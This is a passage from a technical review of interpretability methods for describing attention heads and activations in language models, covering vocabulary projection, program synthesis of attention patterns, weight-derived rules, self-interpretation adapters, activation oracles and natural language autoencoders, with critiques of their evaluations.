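Millidge and Black (2022) had tried this by splitting weight matrices into singular vectors. This expresses an OV circuit as a sum of parts, each of which reads along one direction of the residual stream and writes along another with a certain strength. They projected these directions into the vocabulary and had a language model interpret the resulting lists of tokens. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) and *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) develop this approach further. Elhelo and Geva object that Millidge and Black did not consider which inputs map to which outputs. A list such as "year, decade,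 century" suggests a topic but doesn't show whether the head copies those words or turns each period into a longer one.

Elhelo and Geva keep the inputs and outputs together. Simply taking the highest scores in M would favour tokens with long embedding vectors, and many of the top scores might come from a single row. They instead rank the tokens by saliency, which measures how much the OV circuit stretches a token's embedding:

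σ = ‖e_s W_VO‖ / ‖e_s‖

The bars stand for the length of a vector. For example, an OV circuit might double the first number in a vector and set the second to zero. It would turn (3, 4), which has length 5, into (6, 0), which has length 6, so the saliency is 1.2. The vector (6, 8) would become (12, 0) and also have a saliency of 1.2, although its scores in M would be twice as large. The vector (0, 10) would become (0, 0) and have a saliency of zero. In GPT-2 XL, the sets selected by saliency and by highest score have almost nothing in common.

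The pipeline then has three steps:

1. Take the 30 tokens with the highest saliency.
2. For each one, list the five tokens with the highest scores in its row of M.
3. Give the 30 lists to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and ask for one sentence about the input tokens and one about the clearest pattern in the mappings, or the word "Unclear" if there is none.

For one head in Pythia 6.9B, the lists map "week" to "months", "month" to "year" and "years" to "decade". GPT-4o described this head as connecting periods of time to related, often longer, periods. Another head maps "Roosevelt" to years around 1940 and "Napoleon" to "1800", and GPT-4o described it as linking historical figures and events to relevant years. These descriptions include what each head reads and what it writes in response, which were missing from Neo and colleagues' descriptions.

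Elhelo and Geva ran the pipeline on all 2,224 heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of them. The share was between 60% and 96% in the middle and upper layers, but only 20% to 60% in the early and last layers. The count is slightly conservative because they treated any response containing the letters "clear" as a failure to find a pattern, which would also reject a description containing the word "nuclear".

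### What the human check covers

Five graduate students compared GPT-4o's answers with the lists for 272 heads. They found that in 80% of cases GPT-4o was right about whether there was a pattern. When there was one, GPT-4o described it 95% of the time, and the students rated fewer than 2% of the descriptions as poor.

In 87% of the errors, GPT-4o described a pattern that the students could not see. These rounded figures imply that GPT-4o described patterns for about 180 of the 272 heads, and that the students could not see about 47 of those patterns, roughly a quarter. They also imply that the students saw a pattern in only about half of the heads, so the 62% coverage is probably too high. Some of the disagreements may have arisen because the students counted a pattern only if it appeared in at least 20 of the 30 lists, while the prompt gave GPT-4o no such minimum.

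More importantly, the students judged each description only against the lists, not against the head's behaviour on a text. The correlations and ablations involve a running model, but they test the scores for predefined relations, which GPT-4o did not produce. They are evidence that M is informative about a head, and the human check is evidence that GPT-4o can summarise 30 rows of M. Neither directly tests whether a GPT-4o description correctly predicts what the head will do.

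A summary that fits those rows can also misdescribe the head, because thirty tokens are only about 0.06% of GPT-2's vocabulary. Elhelo and Geva choose tokens on which the OV circuit acts strongly, but the head may rarely attend to them. The prompt is also limited to the one clearest pattern, while 38% of the classified heads in GPT-2 XL implement relations from more than one of the paper's four categories (knowledge, language, algorithms and translation).

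Existing tools would allow a direct test. Someone who had read only the sentence about periods of time could write new pairs, such as "decade" and "century". A researcher could calculate the head's relation score on those pairs, compare it with the head's outputs on real prompts, and check whether ablating the head makes the model worse at completing them. Elhelo and Geva report no such test. Their 80% is not comparable with Neo and colleagues' mean score of 0.575, which measured predictions about heads on new text.

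### What the weights leave out

MAPS uses only the OV circuit. For an induction head, M could show that the head copies tokens but not that it uses a repeated phrase to select which token to copy. Elhelo and Geva suggest adapting MAPS to the QK circuit, which could help identify prompts that trigger a particular operation.

The method is also limited to operations that pairs of single tokens can express. Elhelo and Geva expect it to miss idioms and anything that depends on a token's position. Names that span several tokens are less of a problem than this limit suggests. When they repeated the correlation test with such names in three models, the correlation was higher than for single-token names, or at most 0.05 lower, in 53 of 64 comparisons.

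A deeper cause of the poor coverage of early layers is that multiplying by U makes sense only if a head writes in the form that the last layer uses to choose a token. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, identifies this assumption as the main limitation of vocabulary projection. An early head may instead prepare information for later layers to transform. "Unclear" would then be a correct description of the table, but the head could still have a describable function.

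One possible remedy is to learn the translation into tokens instead of using U. *Attention Lens* (Sakarvadia, Khan and colleagues, 2023) trains a separate matrix, or lens, for each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small. A lens takes a head's output on a particular input and returns a score for every token. It therefore describes single activations, whereas MAPS describes what a head can do across inputs. Training adjusts each lens so that its scores match GPT-2 Small's final prediction as closely as possible.

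That training target makes the results hard to interpret. When a prompt ended with an instruction to print the word "Nazi", the lens for one head ranked "German", "Holocaust" and "Reich" highest. The head may have been promoting those words, or its output may have contained only a faint trace of the topic, from which the lens had learned to guess the whole model's prediction. Each lens has about 38 million parameters, which is enough to learn such associations.

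*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), which studies the residual stream, avoids this problem with a much smaller correction of about 8,000 parameters per layer in Llama. The correction can rescale and shift the numbers in a vector before the projection, but it cannot learn to classify. Sakarvadia and colleagues report that their lenses give richer readings than U does, but they had not yet measured whether those readings match what the heads contribute to the model's predictions.

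## Describing a head as a program or a set of rules

A sentence such as "attends to upcoming punctuation" doesn't specify how the head divides its attention among three commas, or what it does after the last full stop. Anyone who tests the sentence has to fill these gaps, and can fill them in whichever way makes the sentence look right. A program specifies the head's attention in every case, so the tester has no such gaps to fill.

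*ViewLLM*, a 2025 project page by Hayes, Andreas and Li, gives a short Python program for this behaviour. It divides each token's attention equally among all later punctuation marks, or assigns it to the token itself if there are none. For "Yes, he left." the program predicts that "Yes" gives half its weight to the comma and half to the full stop, while "he" gives all of it to the full stop (apart from a tiny amount spread over every position). The program suits only a bidirectional model such as BERT, whose heads can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. Another program on the page runs a grammatical parser and links each word to the words that depend on it.

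Researchers can compare the attention weights a program predicts with the head's real weights number by number. When Neo and colleagues tested their sentences, GPT-4 had to turn each one into a yes or a no, so the score partly depended on how GPT-4 interpreted the sentence. Researchers can also replace the head's weights with the program's in the running model and check whether the model still works.

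### From attention patterns to Python

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026), the same three researchers had a language model write a program for every head in four models: BERT-base (144 heads), GPT-2 Small (144), TinyLlama-1.1B (704) and Llama-3B (672).

They first ran each subject model on TinyStories, a collection of short, simply worded stories, and recorded every head's attention pattern. They listed the largest 2.5% of the attention weights in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens, showing each weight with the pair of tokens it connects. The describer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, then wrote Python functions that take only the text and return a complete attention pattern. These functions could use standard language-processing libraries, for example to find the nouns in a sentence.

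A function that failed to run received the worst possible score. The researchers ranked the others by Jensen-Shannon distance, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. They showed Claude the texts on which the top candidate did best and worst, with the real and predicted patterns side by side, and asked for one revision. Whichever version did better on held-out texts became that head's program. The full set of 1,664 programs cost about $150, or 9 cents per head.

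Keeping only the largest weights makes the prompt manageable but may hide part of what a head does. If a head mostly attends to the first token, nearly all of its largest weights will point there, and the prompt will give Claude little information about the head's other behaviour.

### Measuring the match

To compare a finished program with a head, the researchers used intersection over union (IoU). For each pair of positions, they took the smaller of the real and predicted weights and added these up. They then divided by the sum of the larger ones:

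IoU = Σ min(a, â) / Σ max(a, â)

Here a is a real weight and â is the predicted one. Suppose a token's real weights on three positions are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the program predicts (0.5, 0.5, 0). The smaller values at each position are 0.5, 0.3 and 0, which add up to 0.8. The larger values are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, which add up to 1.2. The IoU is 0.8 / 1.2 = 0.67.

Since the weights in each row add up to 1, the smaller and larger values together always add up to 2. If m is the share of attention that the program puts in the right place, then

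IoU = m / (2 − m)

In the example, m is 0.8. An IoU therefore makes the match look worse than it is. A head with an IoU of 0.69 has about 82% of its attention in the right place.

The mean IoU of the best available program was 69% for GPT-2 Small, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B. BERT's heads were harder to match, which the researchers attribute to its more complex bidirectional patterns. Scores varied widely across heads, with a substantial fraction below 40%.

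A program can get a high IoU by matching where most of a head's attention goes, even if that part is uninteresting. If a head gives 80% of its attention to the first token, a program that always returns "first token" scores 0.8 / 1.2 = 0.67, the same as in the example above, but gives no information about the other 20%. Rare behaviour affects the score even less. If a head attends only to the first token from 95% of positions, and only to an earlier use of the same word from the other 5%, the "first token" program scores 0.95 / 1.05 = 0.90 and misses the only behaviour that depends on the text. Such cases may be common, as the researchers note that many heads in Llama-3B that mainly attend to the first token occasionally carry out some other function.

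### Putting programs in the heads' place

A close match might still miss something the model depends on, so the researchers also replaced heads' attention patterns with the programs' output as the model ran. They began with the heads whose programs had the highest IoU.

This test replaces only the head's attention pattern and leaves its OV circuit unchanged, so a successful replacement is evidence about where the head attends, not about what it writes.

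The main measure of damage was perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step. Replacing 25% of heads with programs raised perplexity by 16%, for example from 10 to 11.6, on the same kind of simple story that Claude had seen when writing the programs. On six multiple-choice benchmarks covering science and common sense, replacing 30% to 40% of heads caused no significant drop in performance. A higher IoU also predicted less damage. Across pairs of heads and programs, the rank correlation between IoU and the increase in perplexity was stronger than −0.9 in every model.

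Results like this need to be compared with substitutes that should fail. When the researchers used a simple positional pattern instead of the programs, TinyLlama's perplexity rose by more than 1,000% after they had changed only 5% of heads. But a bad pattern can do more harm than no pattern, because it makes the head copy irrelevant information into the residual stream. This comparison therefore shows that the programs avoid that harm, but it doesn't show that they supply something the model needs.

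Two other controls are more specific. One gives a head a program from the wrong category to test whether the match between head and program matters. The other sets the head to zero to test whether the model needs its output at all. The zero control matters most for interpreting the headline figures, because much of a language model's attention seems to have very little effect.

### Heads that are easy to replace because they do little

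Many heads use the first token as a sink when nothing in the text is relevant to them. In GPT-2 Small, a substantial fraction of the well-matched heads have programs that do little more than return the first token.

In a model whose heads can look only backwards, the vector at the first position depends only on the first token. If every text opens with the same start marker, a program that makes a head attend only to the first position has it read the same value vector each time and write the same output at every position of every text. Replacing the head with this program therefore amounts to replacing it with a constant. If the model doesn't get worse, the head was carrying little or no information from one position to another.

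Researchers have tested directly whether a model can do without these heads. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, gave each head a sink score, the average share of attention that it pays to the start marker. They then removed one head at a time and measured accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Removing a head with a high sink score made almost no difference, while some heads with low scores mattered. They also removed many high-scoring heads together:

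| Subject model | Share removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 0.648 | 0.641 | 10.21 | 11.27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 0.649 | 0.643 | 17.31 | 19.87 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 0.716 | 0.694 | 10.18 | 13.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 0.673 | 0.631 | 7.71 | 20.55 |

Accuracy, averaged over eight multiple-choice tasks, fell by only about four percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B even though perplexity nearly tripled. Multiple-choice accuracy therefore appears to be an insensitive measure, and the finding that programs can replace 30% to 40% of heads without hurting benchmark performance is weak evidence that the programs capture what those heads do. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* concedes that many of the high-scoring programs are not complex, and that some models may have improved slightly at low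 levels of replacement because replacing heads resembled removing them.

The perplexity result is harder to dismiss. Removing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by 34% in Gemma-3-12B and 167% in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 16% when a quarter of the heads were replaced with programs. The models and texts differ, and simple stories are easier to predict, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the programs probably preserve something that removal would destroy, though for first-token heads that might be only the constant.

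Sok and colleagues found the clearest redundancy in deep layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing early heads with high sink scores sometimes lowered accuracy. First-token programs are most common in GPT-2's early layers, where these findings give the weakest support for treating such heads as removable.

A head's attention pattern doesn't fully show how much the head contributes. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared twelve ways of spotting inactive heads in 14 models. On average, they could set the outputs of more than 12% of heads to zero, choosing the heads separately for each text, and keep MMLU accuracy within 1% of the original. The best measure for most models was the length of a head's output vector compared with those of other heads in the same layer. Looking only for heads that attend to the first token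 would have missed more than 7% of the inactive ones.

Some heads have a varied and specific-looking attention pattern, but the value vectors they average are close to zero. The model would behave the same way whether a program matched such a pattern exactly or got it entirely wrong. Measuring the length of a head's output vector takes little compute and would help to separate informative substitutions from those that couldn't have failed.

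A program should also beat a fixed pattern that ignores the words. *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (Hassid, Peng and colleagues, 2022) averaged each head's attention pattern over many texts and used that average for every input, in BERT and two of its successors, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. Replacing half of the heads caused little or no loss on six language tasks, and replacing all of them caused an average relative drop of 8%. With all heads replaced, the smaller RoBERTa model's score fell from 0.91 to 0.87 at judging sentiment and from 0.47 to 0.31 at judging whether sentences are grammatical.

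Hassid and colleagues trained a new classifier on top of each altered model, which could have made up for some of the damage, and they found that stronger models lost more performance. Their figures therefore don't carry over directly to Llama-3B. But the work on programs lacks the comparison they used, with each head's own average pattern, and includes only a general positional baseline. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of a program's success comes from responding to the text and how much from reproducing the positions the head usually attends to.

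### Programs written for other heads

The 69%, 74% and 79% are scores for the best program in the whole library for that model. The program that Claude wrote from a head's own attention patterns often fitted that head less well than a program written for a different head.

This result may be less serious than it sounds, because the library contains many near-copies, such as several programs that put most of their weight on the first token and differ in how they spread the rest. A head's own program can score slightly below one of these, and in TinyLlama it competes with 703 others. The size of the gap is therefore more informative than how often the head's own program loses. The researchers report that the best program consistently beats the head's own, and they take this as a sign that some programs are general enough to approximate many heads.

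That generality is useful for anyone who wants to run a model with simpler parts, but less useful for describing a head. Claude's program summarises one head's attention on some stories. If another head's program fits better, the summary either missed something or included detail peculiar to those stories. The best-fitting program may instead be too general, because if it fits dozens of heads equally well, it can't explain why the model has dozens of them. In Llama-3B, a small set of recurring programs covers nearly all layers. The researchers think the library identifies the right family for most heads but can't tell heads in the same family apart.

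A program's name and comments need the same caution. Claude wrote them in plain English, and the researchers also had Claude sort the programs into six categories. When a program is reused for a new head, it keeps its description, which Claude did not write for that head. If the program uses a parser to find a sentence's subject but scores well mainly because it sends leftover attention to the first token, its name will be misleading for both heads.

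### Rules for parts of a head's output

A program for an attention pattern leaves out the OV circuit. Friedman and colleagues cover both the QK and OV circuits by describing individual features of a head's output rather than the whole head. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of each head in GPT-2 Small to split it into 2,048 features, then asked which features of the incoming residual stream turn each output feature on or off.

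For an output feature u, two numbers from the weights answer most of this question:

value-score(k) = d_kᵀ W_Vᵀ u

attention-score(q, k) = d_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d_k

Here d_k is the direction of an input feature k at the position the head might read from, and d_q is the direction of an input feature q at the current position. The value score measures how strongly k would activate the output feature if the head attended to it. The attention score measures how strongly q makes the head attend to k. These scores yield three kinds of rule.

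A skip-gram rule applies when both scores are positive. In one first-layer feature, the strongest pair has "If" as the earlier word and "then" as the current one, so the feature should be active at "then" when "If" has appeared before. This rule accounts for most of the feature's behaviour in the paper's examples. A feature that responds to text about cars needs a longer list of rules, pairing earlier words like "vehicle" and "truck" with later words like "cruise".

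In an absence rule, a third input feature suppresses the output. Another first-layer feature is active at "com" when "://" has appeared earlier, so it appears to detect the ends of web addresses. But if the text contains "twitter", the head attends to that word instead, and the feature is suppressed. The value score for "twitter" is only −0.007, compared with 0.119 for "://", so "twitter" suppresses the feature almost entirely by drawing attention away from "://".

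For example, suppose "://" has an attention score of 2 and a value of 1, and one neutral word has a score and value of 0. Softmax gives "://" a weight of 0.88, so the output is 0.88. If we add a distracting word with a score of 3 and a value of −0.05, the weight on "://" drops to 0.26, the distracting word gets a weight of 0.71, and the output falls to about 0.22.

A describer that sees only the texts that activate this feature most strongly is unlikely to discover the exception. Those texts would contain web addresses, but few or none from Twitter, and nothing in them would reveal the omission. The describer would write "ends of web addresses", and the description would seem complete. The best argument for taking rules from the weights is that the exception is visible there, as a high attention score next to a negative value score.

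Counting rules depend on how often a word occurs. One feature in GPT-2's first layer tends to be more active when "games" appears several times. A head can count if the first token acts as a sink that also receives attention. If the sink has a score of 3 and each "games" has a score of 1, one occurrence gets 12% of the attention, while four together get 35%. An output feature with a threshold between these values would be active only with four occurrences.

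### Finding the rules and testing them

The residual-stream autoencoder has 24,576 features, which gives about 600 million possible pairs per output feature. Friedman and colleagues kept only the 100 input features with the highest value scores and, for each, the 100 current-position features that attend to it most. They ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs in two ways. In one, they multiplied the attention and value scores, which requires only the weights. In the other, they ran the model on a small set of texts and measured how much the output feature would change if a pair's contribution to the attention changed slightly.

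To test the rules, the researchers predicted that an output feature would be active whenever any of its selected pairs was present in a text. The text-based ranking identified more of the active cases with fewer rules but also produced more false positives. The researchers conclude that around 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of features well. Features in later layers needed more rules, and the predictions for them were still worse.

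These predictions used only skip-gram rules, although absence rules seem to be common. The paper gives the share of first-layer features with an absence rule as over a quarter in one place and over a third in another. Across layers, the researchers found a distracting feature for most features. To confirm the effect, they took texts that activate a first-layer feature and inserted one to four copies of the distracting word at the start. On average, the feature became less active with each added copy.

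The test of the skip-gram rules could hardly have detected such exceptions, because it used the texts with the highest activations as active examples and random texts as inactive ones. Random texts seldom contain a web address, let alone a Twitter one, so a rule that ignores the exception would score almost as well as one that includes it. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that this choice of examples favours rules that are too broad. A much harder test would use texts that satisfy a rule but leave the feature inactive, and researchers could use the weights to look for them.

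The search also assumes that the same input feature attracts attention and supplies the value. This assumption fails for a feature that is active after an adjective, because the head attends to the previous word based on its position, but the word's meaning determines what the head copies. Translating rules into words is only straightforward in the first layer, where each input vector corresponds to a token. In later layers, an input feature must itself be described before a rule that mentions it can be understood.

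Even if every rule were correct, there would be too many to give a readable account of a head. With 2,048 output features and 100 rules for each, a single head could need about 200,000 rules, while many of the Python programs are short enough to read at a glance. Friedman and colleagues suggest complementing the rules with more abstract descriptions of what the model computes, such as natural-language ones.

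## Having a language model describe its own internal vectors

The methods covered so far describe a head from texts, weights or attention patterns. Another approach puts an activation directly into a language model and asks the model to describe it. The describer is usually the subject model or a copy of it, because it already processes vectors of this kind. Researchers developed this approach for the residual stream and sparse-autoencoder features, not for heads.

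### Inserting an activation in place of a word

SelfIE (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) and Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024), a more general framework, need no training. A researcher runs the subject model on a text and saves one activation, then gives the model a new prompt containing a placeholder word and overwrites the placeholder's vector with the saved activation. *Self-explaining SAE features* (Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues, 2024) used the prompt "What is the meaning of the word 'X'?" and began the answer with "The meaning of the word 'X' is". The model then completes the sentence as if the activation were a word.

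The activation fits because all residual-stream vectors in a model have the same number of dimensions, whichever layer they come from. The model may still be unable to interpret it, because early layers normally receive word vectors, while an activation from layer 20 has already been through 20 layers.

Before inserting the activation h, the researcher multiplies it by a number α, the scale. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that the description depends heavily on the scale. A scale that was too low led to contradictory explanations, and one that was too high led to generic ones, such as "a word, phrase, or sequence of words used to refer to something specific".

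The first problem arises partly because layer normalisation makes the size of the update a layer adds to the stream depend little on the size of the vector it reads. Suppose the inserted vector has magnitude 1 and the first layer adds an update of magnitude 3 at right angles to it. The cosine similarity between the result and the inserted vector (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) is then only 0.32. If the inserted vector has magnitude 30, the similarity is 0.995. Updates can therefore overwhelm a small vector before the model has interpreted it. A very large vector hardly changes from layer to layer, so the model may be unable to process it as it would a word.

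The answers remain fluent even when the scale is wrong. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, give the example of a feature that is active on code for event handlers, the parts of a program that respond to events such as a mouse click. At three scales, the untrained method described this feature as a small hill, a device that detects and reports an event, and a formal meeting. Someone who saw only one of these answers could not tell from the wording that it was wrong.

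Kharlapenko and colleagues tried to choose the scale automatically. One measure compares the inserted direction with the residual stream at the end of the prompt, to check whether the direction is still present there. Another is the model's uncertainty about the first word of its answer, which tends to rise when the explanation becomes generic. Combining the two worked better than either alone.

They tested the method on features of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, and compared its explanations with labels that GPT-3.5 had written from activating texts. They then examined 100 features for which a larger model judged that the two explanations disagreed. On a lenient reading, Gemma's explanation alone was correct for 33 features and the GPT-3.5 label alone for 9. On a strict reading, the figures were 20 and 21. The GPT-3.5 labels were also a weak baseline, because GPT-3.5 had seen only a few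 examples per feature.

The lenient and strict results differ partly because the model is prompted to give a meaning. For a feature active on the word "compile", the model explained what compiling is without identifying the word. For a feature active on words starting with "Char", it gave definitions that seemed to come from "charity" and "charming", which don't reveal the spelling rule. Prompting the model instead to repeat the placeholder four times recovered some of these tokens.

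This limitation would matter for heads. The function of a head that copies names or attends to the previous token is easy to state but has little to do with the meaning of any word. Asking the model what the head's output means could produce a definition of whatever the head copied.

### Training a small adapter

Pepper and colleagues keep the subject model frozen and train only the step that prepares the vector for insertion. Their simplest useful adapter is

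f(h) = αh + b

where α is a single learned number and b is a learned vector, called the bias, with as many entries as h. For Llama-3.1-8B this makes 4,097 adjustable numbers. The training data are pairs of vectors and labels, such as sparse-autoencoder features with the descriptions that another model wrote for them. Training adjusts α and b until the frozen model assigns a high probability to the right label.

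The bias produces about 85% of the improvement in that probability, as measured by the training loss on held-out features. But the bias is the same for every input, so it can't contain information about any particular vector. Pepper and colleagues describe it as a default interpretation that also sets the format. For example, an adapter trained on labels in capital letters produces answers in capital letters, and one that receives a zero vector produces a generic label. Some of that 85% may therefore come from learning how labels are usually written.

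The researchers tested the descriptions of features with generation scoring. They gave a description to a language model, asked it for texts that match, and measured how often the feature was active on those texts. They also measured detection, which tests whether a description can be used to identify the existing texts on which the feature is active. The detection score, F1, combines the share of selected texts on which the feature is active with the share of all texts activating the feature that were selected. A perfect score is 1.

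These are the results for held-out features of Llama-3.3-70B:

| Source of the description | Generation score | Detection F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained SelfIE | 48.1% | 0.538 |
| Original labels | 50.0% | 0.673 |
| Original labels plus five paraphrases | 60.4% | 0.701 |
| Adapter with scale and bias | 66.8% | 0.760 |
| Adapter with additional parameters | 69.7% | 0.747 |

The best adapter scores almost 20 percentage points higher on generation than the kind of labels it learned from. This comparison favors the adapter, because the researchers selected from six descriptions generated at different scales, while the six copies of each original label were identical. The paraphrases are a fairer comparison because they also offer six candidates, and the adapter's lead over them is half as large.

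An adapter can outperform its training labels because their errors partly cancel out, for example when some labels are too broad and others too narrow. An adapter with few parameters can't memorise each error, so it learns the general relationship between vectors and descriptions. Pepper and colleagues compare this with a regression line, which can be more accurate than the noisy points used to fit it. For the event-handler feature, the original label, "The assistant should complete a code snippet", scored 2%, while the adapter's description, "Event listener and callback function definitions in code", scored 100%.

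Such extreme cases are rare. In one set of 4,541 features from the 8B model, only 30 had an adapter description that scored 100% while the original label and its paraphrases all scored zero. On another set of features from an 8B model, the best adapter only matched the original labels on detection, with both at an F1 of 0.722.

Replacing α with a full matrix gives the adapter 16.8 million adjustable numbers. This version did worse on features, mostly memorising the ones it was trained on. On vectors for Wikipedia topics, however, descriptions produced with the full matrix pointed to the right topic 94% of the time, compared with 1% for untrained SelfIE. Pepper and colleagues made these vectors by taking the activation for "Tell me about" followed by a topic and subtracting the average over topics. The topic vectors vary mainly within about 200 of 4,096 dimensions, which limits how much the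 matrix can memorise.

The researchers also tried the adapters on ordinary activations, which mix many pieces of information. They used prompts that require an unstated intermediate step, such as "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", which the model completes with "Athens" without mentioning Plato. Across 500 such prompts, the missing person or thing appeared at least once in a trained adapter's descriptions for 91%, compared with 56% for untrained SelfIE.

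The "at least once" criterion applies to many descriptions, because the researchers generated ten at every layer and token. A 15-token prompt in a 32-layer model therefore produces 4,800. Among questions where both methods succeeded, only 4.3% of the trained adapter's descriptions contained the answer, against 0.4% for the untrained method. The adapter makes the information much easier to find for a researcher who already knows to look for "Plato", but someone reading a single description would probably miss it.

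### Training a model to explain itself

Instead of adapting the vector, researchers can fine-tune the describer. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, generate questions about a subject model, obtain the answers by experiment, and train a describer to reproduce those answers. They use three kinds of question:

- Feature descriptions: what inputs activate a given direction in the residual stream?
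- Activation patching: if a vector from one run replaces a vector in another, how does the output change?
- Input ablation: if part of the prompt is removed, how does the output change?

For features, the training answers are existing labels. For activation patching, the researchers run the subject model on a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" and replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". They record whether the answer changes from France and, if so, to what. For input ablation, they remove a hint from a multiple-choice question and record the subject model's new answer. In each case, training raises the probability that the describer assigns to the recorded answer. The subject model stays frozen, so when a model "explains itself", a fine-tuned copy is explaining the original.

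Li and colleagues used this set-up to test what they call the privileged access hypothesis, that a model can learn to explain its own computations better than another model can. They trained several describers on features of Llama-3.1-8B, and a judge model compared their descriptions of held-out features with existing labels. They also tested the describers on whole residual-stream activations, which the training had not included. For these, a simulator used each description to predict how strongly other texts would align with the activation's direction, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and actual alignment.

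| Describer | Features (judge score) | Whole activations (correlation × 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the subject model | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained projection | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
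| Untrained SelfIE, best of five scales | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The subject model describes its own vectors better than Qwen3-8B, which is from a different family, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. But Llama-3-8B does just as well as the subject model, and the instruction-tuned version is only slightly behind on whole activations. With Gemma-2-9B as the subject, the instruction-tuned version beats the subject model by 57 to 43 on features. This is evidence that a describer benefits from having internal vectors similar to the subject's, not that a model has special access to itself. Li and colleagues report that descriptions generally improve as the two models' activations become more alike.

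Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B are at a disadvantage partly because they receive the subject's vectors through a projection, a matrix that converts them into the describer's own format. Starting the 70B model with a projection already trained to match the subject's activations to its own raised its score on whole activations from 12.6 to 33.8. Qwen3-8B started with a random projection, so its score may understate what an unrelated model could do with a better one.

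Judging by the scores, whole activations are also much harder to describe than features. Training raised the subject model's score on whole activations by only about six points over the best of five untrained attempts. The larger gains on features come from the kind of vector the describer saw in training.

The other two tasks gave a larger advantage to self-explanation. These figures are the percentages of answers that matched the experimental result exactly:

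| Subject model | Describer | Activation patching | Input ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7 | 56.7 |

Each model predicts itself better than the other model does. In the input-ablation task, however, the describer receives only the text of the question and hint, with no internal vector. A high score shows that a model can learn to predict its own answers, which it could do by answering the question the same way the subject does.

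Something similar may explain most of the activation-patching result. When Li and colleagues withheld the inserted vector and trained Qwen3-8B on the rest of the prompt, its score fell only from 64.0 to 59.9, still higher than Llama-3.1-8B's 54.1 with the vector. Qwen's advantage in explaining Qwen seems to come mainly from being able to predict how Qwen tends to respond. The vector adds some information, but these scores would greatly overstate how well the describer reads it.

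### Asking questions about an activation

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train a describer to answer any question about an activation, building on an earlier method called LatentQA. A prompt to the oracle contains one or more placeholders for activations, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The researchers avoid choosing a scale by adding a vector of matching length:

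h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the vector already at the placeholder after the oracle's second layer, and v is the activation to insert. If h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 2), the formula scales v to (0, 5) and adds it to h, giving (3, 9).

The oracle trains on roughly one million examples from three tasks. In the first, it answers questions about the instructions that a chatbot received. In the second, it answers yes-or-no questions from existing classification datasets. In the third, it receives activations from a stretch of text and predicts up to 20 tokens before or after it. The third task needs no human labels, so researchers can generate as many examples as they like.

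The oracles could answer some questions very different from this training. In one test, the subject models had been fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without stating it. An oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method based on the model's internals. The wording of a question can also provide a cue. For example, an oracle asked whether the user speaks Russian could give a plausible answer without using the activation.

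### Natural language autoencoders

Training a model on labels or questions limits what it can learn to report about an activation. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (NLAs) remove this limit by training on the activation itself. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) pair a verbalizer, which describes the activation in text, with a reconstructor, which must rebuild the activation from that text alone. If the text omits something important, the reconstruction should be worse.

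The verbalizer has the same architecture as the subject model. It receives a fixed prompt that asks for an explanation of a vector, with the activation inserted where a placeholder's word vector would go. The researchers scale every activation to the same length, then multiply it by a fixed number. A large number worked best, and the researchers suspect this is because it lets the vector pass through the early layers almost unchanged until it reaches layers that can read it.

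The reconstructor is a shortened copy of the subject model. If the activation comes from layer 20, the reconstructor contains only the first 20 layers. It takes the explanation as input, and a learned linear transformation turns the vector at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

#### The reconstruction loss

The score for an explanation z of an activation h is the squared distance between h and the reconstruction R(z). Training reduces the average of this distance over many activations and explanations:

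L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

To make results easier to interpret, the researchers report the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the mean activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. For example, if activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from the mean and the reconstructions miss by 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

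FVE weights each direction by how much activations vary along it, so a direction with little variation adds little to the score, even if the model depends on it. An explanation could therefore have a high FVE and still omit the part of an activation that determines the next word.

#### The warm start

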